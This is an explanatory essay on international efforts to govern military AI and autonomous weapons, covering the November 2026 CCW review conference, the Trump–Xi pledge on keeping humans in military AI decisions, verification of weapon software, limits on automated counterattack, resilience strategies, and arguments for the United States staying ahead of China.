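The main forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already bans blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind all parties.

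In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature". Two years later Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the resulting draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 supporters by early September 2026. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

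The review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November had to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the positions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the supporters, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty or open to the idea. Most governments argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia replied that the existing laws already cover such weapons, and also raised procedural objections.

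The talks ended in a compromise early on 21 November. The experts will "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether it should be binding. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", and the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

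Both judgements are defensible. The experts now have to draft a whole instrument instead of elements of one, but any party can still block a treaty in 2028. By then, if its plans hold, the Pentagon will have spent more than two years deploying each new commercial AI model within 30 days of its release.

Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, without the United States and Russia. Campaigners did this with landmines after CCW talks in 1996 fell short of a ban, and most of the world's states have since joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving. All five border Russia, which had never joined, and they were no longer willing to be the only side without mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure wherever a member feared a neighbour that had not joined.

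Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might miss much of what has changed. The United Nations describes these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That description covers a drone that searches for its own target, but not software that proposes 6,000 strikes to six officers who approve nearly all of them, because a person formally decides on each strike.

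### Shenzhen and Paris

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the promise. In the first, people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Taken literally, this would rule out the automatic defences that warships have carried for decades. In the second, "no major military operation" should start without a person. This would forbid almost nothing that armed forces plan to do, and would let drones choose their own targets once somebody had ordered the operation.

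Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). They may clarify it in the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which they agreed on in September and which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

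The statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 was narrower and clearer, because it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. Neither agreement provides for inspections, but they matter less for the 2024 statement. For nuclear launches g is probably low, so a state that trusts its rival has no reason to break its word. The newer understanding also covers conventional weapons, where a state may gain a real advantage by automating when its rival does not, so a promise without checks is much weaker there.

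Ten days before the Shenzhen meeting, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. These alerts could help armed forces that buy the same models, but a company will probably not be free to report a failure on a classified American network.

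The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, provides for outside audits and for safety controls within AI companies. In *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) objects that the accord does not regulate autonomous weapons and is not legally binding. These documents show that governments and companies recognise the danger, but so far they have done little to change anyone's incentives.

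### Small steps between rivals

Confidence-building measures require less of governments than treaties do, because they aim to reduce risk through openness and cooperation, without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement the day before the ABM Treaty. They agreed, without giving up any ships, that their warships would stop aiming guns at each other in mock attacks and would signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together, and that naval officers would meet every year to discuss what had gone wrong. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous craft.

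RAND's wargame about a crisis in East Asia shows where a hotline might help. The American players could have used one to ask whether anyone had intended the one-ship blockade that China's AI had ordered. The answer might have been a lie, or the Chinese officers might not have understood the order either, but even an admission of their confusion would have been useful.

Measures that rivals would refuse if they were cheating are more informative. Suppose a state is 60 per cent sure that its rival is holding back, and asks it to let observers watch an exercise. A restrained rival would accept 90 per cent of the time and a cheating one 30 per cent. If the rival accepts, the state's confidence rises to 82 per cent, above the 67 per cent it needs at g = 2.5. If the rival refuses, confidence falls to 18 per cent, so the request can do harm if a restrained rival refuses for another reason, such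 as protecting a secret radio. The state would learn nothing from an acceptance if a cheating rival were just as likely to accept as a restrained one.

When a race is close, revealing how capable one's software is may encourage a rival to cut corners. Telling a rival how an uncrewed ship will behave when another vessel approaches is less risky and more useful in a crisis. Measures like this are the easiest to agree on quickly, but they mainly reduce misunderstanding. They do little about a rival that understands the situation and automates because doing so gives it an advantage.

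### Checking software

A treaty that limits military AI would need stronger checks. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors solved a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from the outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Experts built a detector that distinguished the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both sides could accept the result because any trained expert could repeat the physical measurement.

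Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. In any case, an inspector would have to establish several different things about a weapon:

- **Which software it runs.** A hash, a short code calculated from a file, changes if anyone alters the file. Inspectors can use it to confirm that a drone carries an approved program.
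- **What that software does.** A hash does not answer this. The owner would have to let inspectors study or test the program, which could teach a rival how to defeat it.
- **What it will run tomorrow.** An army can replace approved software with a more autonomous version after the inspectors leave.

The third problem is the hardest. If an army has secretly changed a tenth of its drones, inspectors who examine a random sample of 30 will find at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. It is feasible, then, to catch a violation that exists on the day of inspection. But an update might take minutes, so a fleet could break the rules soon after passing. The Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, took years to build, which gave the Americans years of warning.

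Physical checks are more promising for the largest AI models, which need data centres full of specialised chips that inspectors could count. Such checks might support an agreement about who develops the most powerful systems, but they would not cover the guidance software used in Ukraine, which runs on a small computer inside each drone. States could instead agree to limit visible things, such as where they station long-range drones or how close uncrewed ships may come to a border. Satellites can check compliance with such rules, so nobody needs to inspect the onboard computers.

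### Brakes on automated weapons

A state can limit its own automated responses without waiting for an agreement. Suppose a weapon fires by mistake, and every shot by either side has a 90 per cent chance of drawing an automatic reply. The exchange would last ten shots on average. If the side that fired first requires an officer to approve any further shot, and this cuts its chance of replying to 50 per cent, the average falls to about 3.5 shots. If the other side adopts the same rule, it falls to 2. One state acting alone can thus achieve about four-fifths of the reduction that both could achieve together. By the one-actor test, this part of the danger is less structural than it appears.

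An enemy who knows about the pause may attack during it, so the pause should not cover missile defense. Interceptors can keep shooting down missiles automatically, because destroying a missile in flight kills nobody on the other side. An officer would have to approve fire at the ship or crew that launched the missile. Unlike a trading halt, this rule binds only those who choose it, so it will last only if commanders think it puts them at little disadvantage.

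National rules can make such limits permanent. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Weapons must be tested under realistic conditions, and they must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though supervised defences of ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent.

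The directive shows that a major power can write detailed rules for itself without a treaty. But because it is not set by law, the Pentagon can change it, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can apparently waive it. A rule that may be gone next year gives a rival little reason to relax. Congress could make the directive more credible by turning its main requirements into law, since repealing a law takes a public vote.

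### Riding out a rival's lead

A state can also prepare to survive being slower than its rival. Cold War planners spoke of "riding out" an attack, which meant absorbing the first strike and retaliating afterwards instead of launching missiles on warning. Missiles on submarines or in strong silos made this possible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), applies the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering a rival's fast-changing AI weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whoever develops AGI first, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

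This raises b, the score of a state that holds back alone, and probably lowers the rival's g, because the rival gains less by attacking a resilient country. It also needs no treaty, inspections or trust, which are large advantages over everything the diplomats in Geneva discussed.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, makes a related argument about AI across the whole economy. Jackson compares the race to build advanced AI to a sprint. A marathon follows, in which countries collect the benefits and pay for the accidents. A runner-up that handles accidents better could overtake the winner. In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but has costs 5 per cent lower.

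An invented example shows when this works. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the runner-up starts four years late but loses 5% less to accidents. If the winner loses 95 a year, it gains 5 overall, while the runner-up loses 90.25 and gains 9.75. The runner-up's total gains catch up about eight years after the winner starts. If the winner loses only 20 a year to accidents, catching up takes 324 years. Jackson likewise finds that resilience matters more as AI becomes more dangerous. He also assumes that the winner lets the longer competition take place, but a country with a large military lead might use it to stop its rivals from catching up.

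Resilience can also look threatening. A state that protects its submarines and the links to their commanders can wait out a crisis without giving its rival a new reason to worry. But if it protects itself so well that the rival could no longer retaliate, the rival may fear a first strike, which is the concern that led to the ABM Treaty. A government that follows Frelinger and Mueller's advice would have to consider how each countermeasure looks to its rival.

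A more aggressive way to reduce the gain from a lead is to threaten to sabotage it. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter any attempt at AI dominance by threatening cyberattacks or other sabotage. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises it as a "hyperactive" version of nuclear deterrence with a constant danger of pre-emptive action. The attack that would trigger nuclear retaliation is usually obvious, but spies may misjudge the laboratory progress that would trigger sabotage, which makes resilience a much safer way to lower g.

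### The case for staying ahead

Those who want the United States to seek a lead argue that restraint rewards countries that cheat. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Software is easier to hide than a biological weapons factory. The United States would also find it harder to cheat than China would, because its soldiers talk to reporters and its suppliers go to court. Under an agreement that nobody can check, the more open country would probably get 0 while its rival got g.

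On this view, a lead is also good for peace. A government that expects to lose a war has little reason to start one. The leading country can also be careful, since in Armstrong and colleagues' race model a team with a large lead skimps less on safety. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. He saw no conflict between staying ahead and the understanding with Xi.

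Mahmood reports that American AI laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones by some estimates, and that American policymakers want to extend this lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. They would do this by closing loopholes in export controls, because China makes only about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as the United States and gets most of the rest of its computing power from American chips that it smuggles in or uses remotely. China might then accept a deal quickly, for fear of a worse one later.

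Two Cold War cases offer some support for this. In 1969 the US Senate approved an American missile defence system by a single vote, and supporters later said the system had given Moscow a reason to sign the ABM Treaty. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and four years later the Soviet Union agreed to scrap its own missiles of that type.

The argument about cheating is convincing for promises that nobody can verify, and governments should not stake their security on such promises. It is much weaker against hotlines, resilience or limits on automated counterattack, because these leave a state no worse off, or only slightly worse off, if its rival cheats. A country can adopt all of these measures while pursuing a lead.

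Staying ahead is less certain to deter a rival. A rival that expects to fall permanently behind may act while it still can, as in RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario. The lead may also be worth less than either side believes. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence first would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. In that case, the United States could alarm China by pursuing an advantage it would struggle to use.

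The historical examples do not show that a large lead brings agreement. In 1969 the Soviet Union was already building a missile defence around Moscow, and by 1983 it had hundreds of SS-20s. Both times, American weapons helped to restore a balance and gave Washington something to trade. The United States did have a large lead in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, and it proposed to place atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

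Mahmood finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to regulate a vital technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or restricted the other state's development. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 comes close. The United States scrapped battleships it could have afforded to finish, and Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States. But Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

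A two-year lead could therefore make China more willing to sign an agreement and the United States less willing to give anything up. If Beijing also decided to negotiate only when it was ahead, the two governments would never want to talk at the same time.
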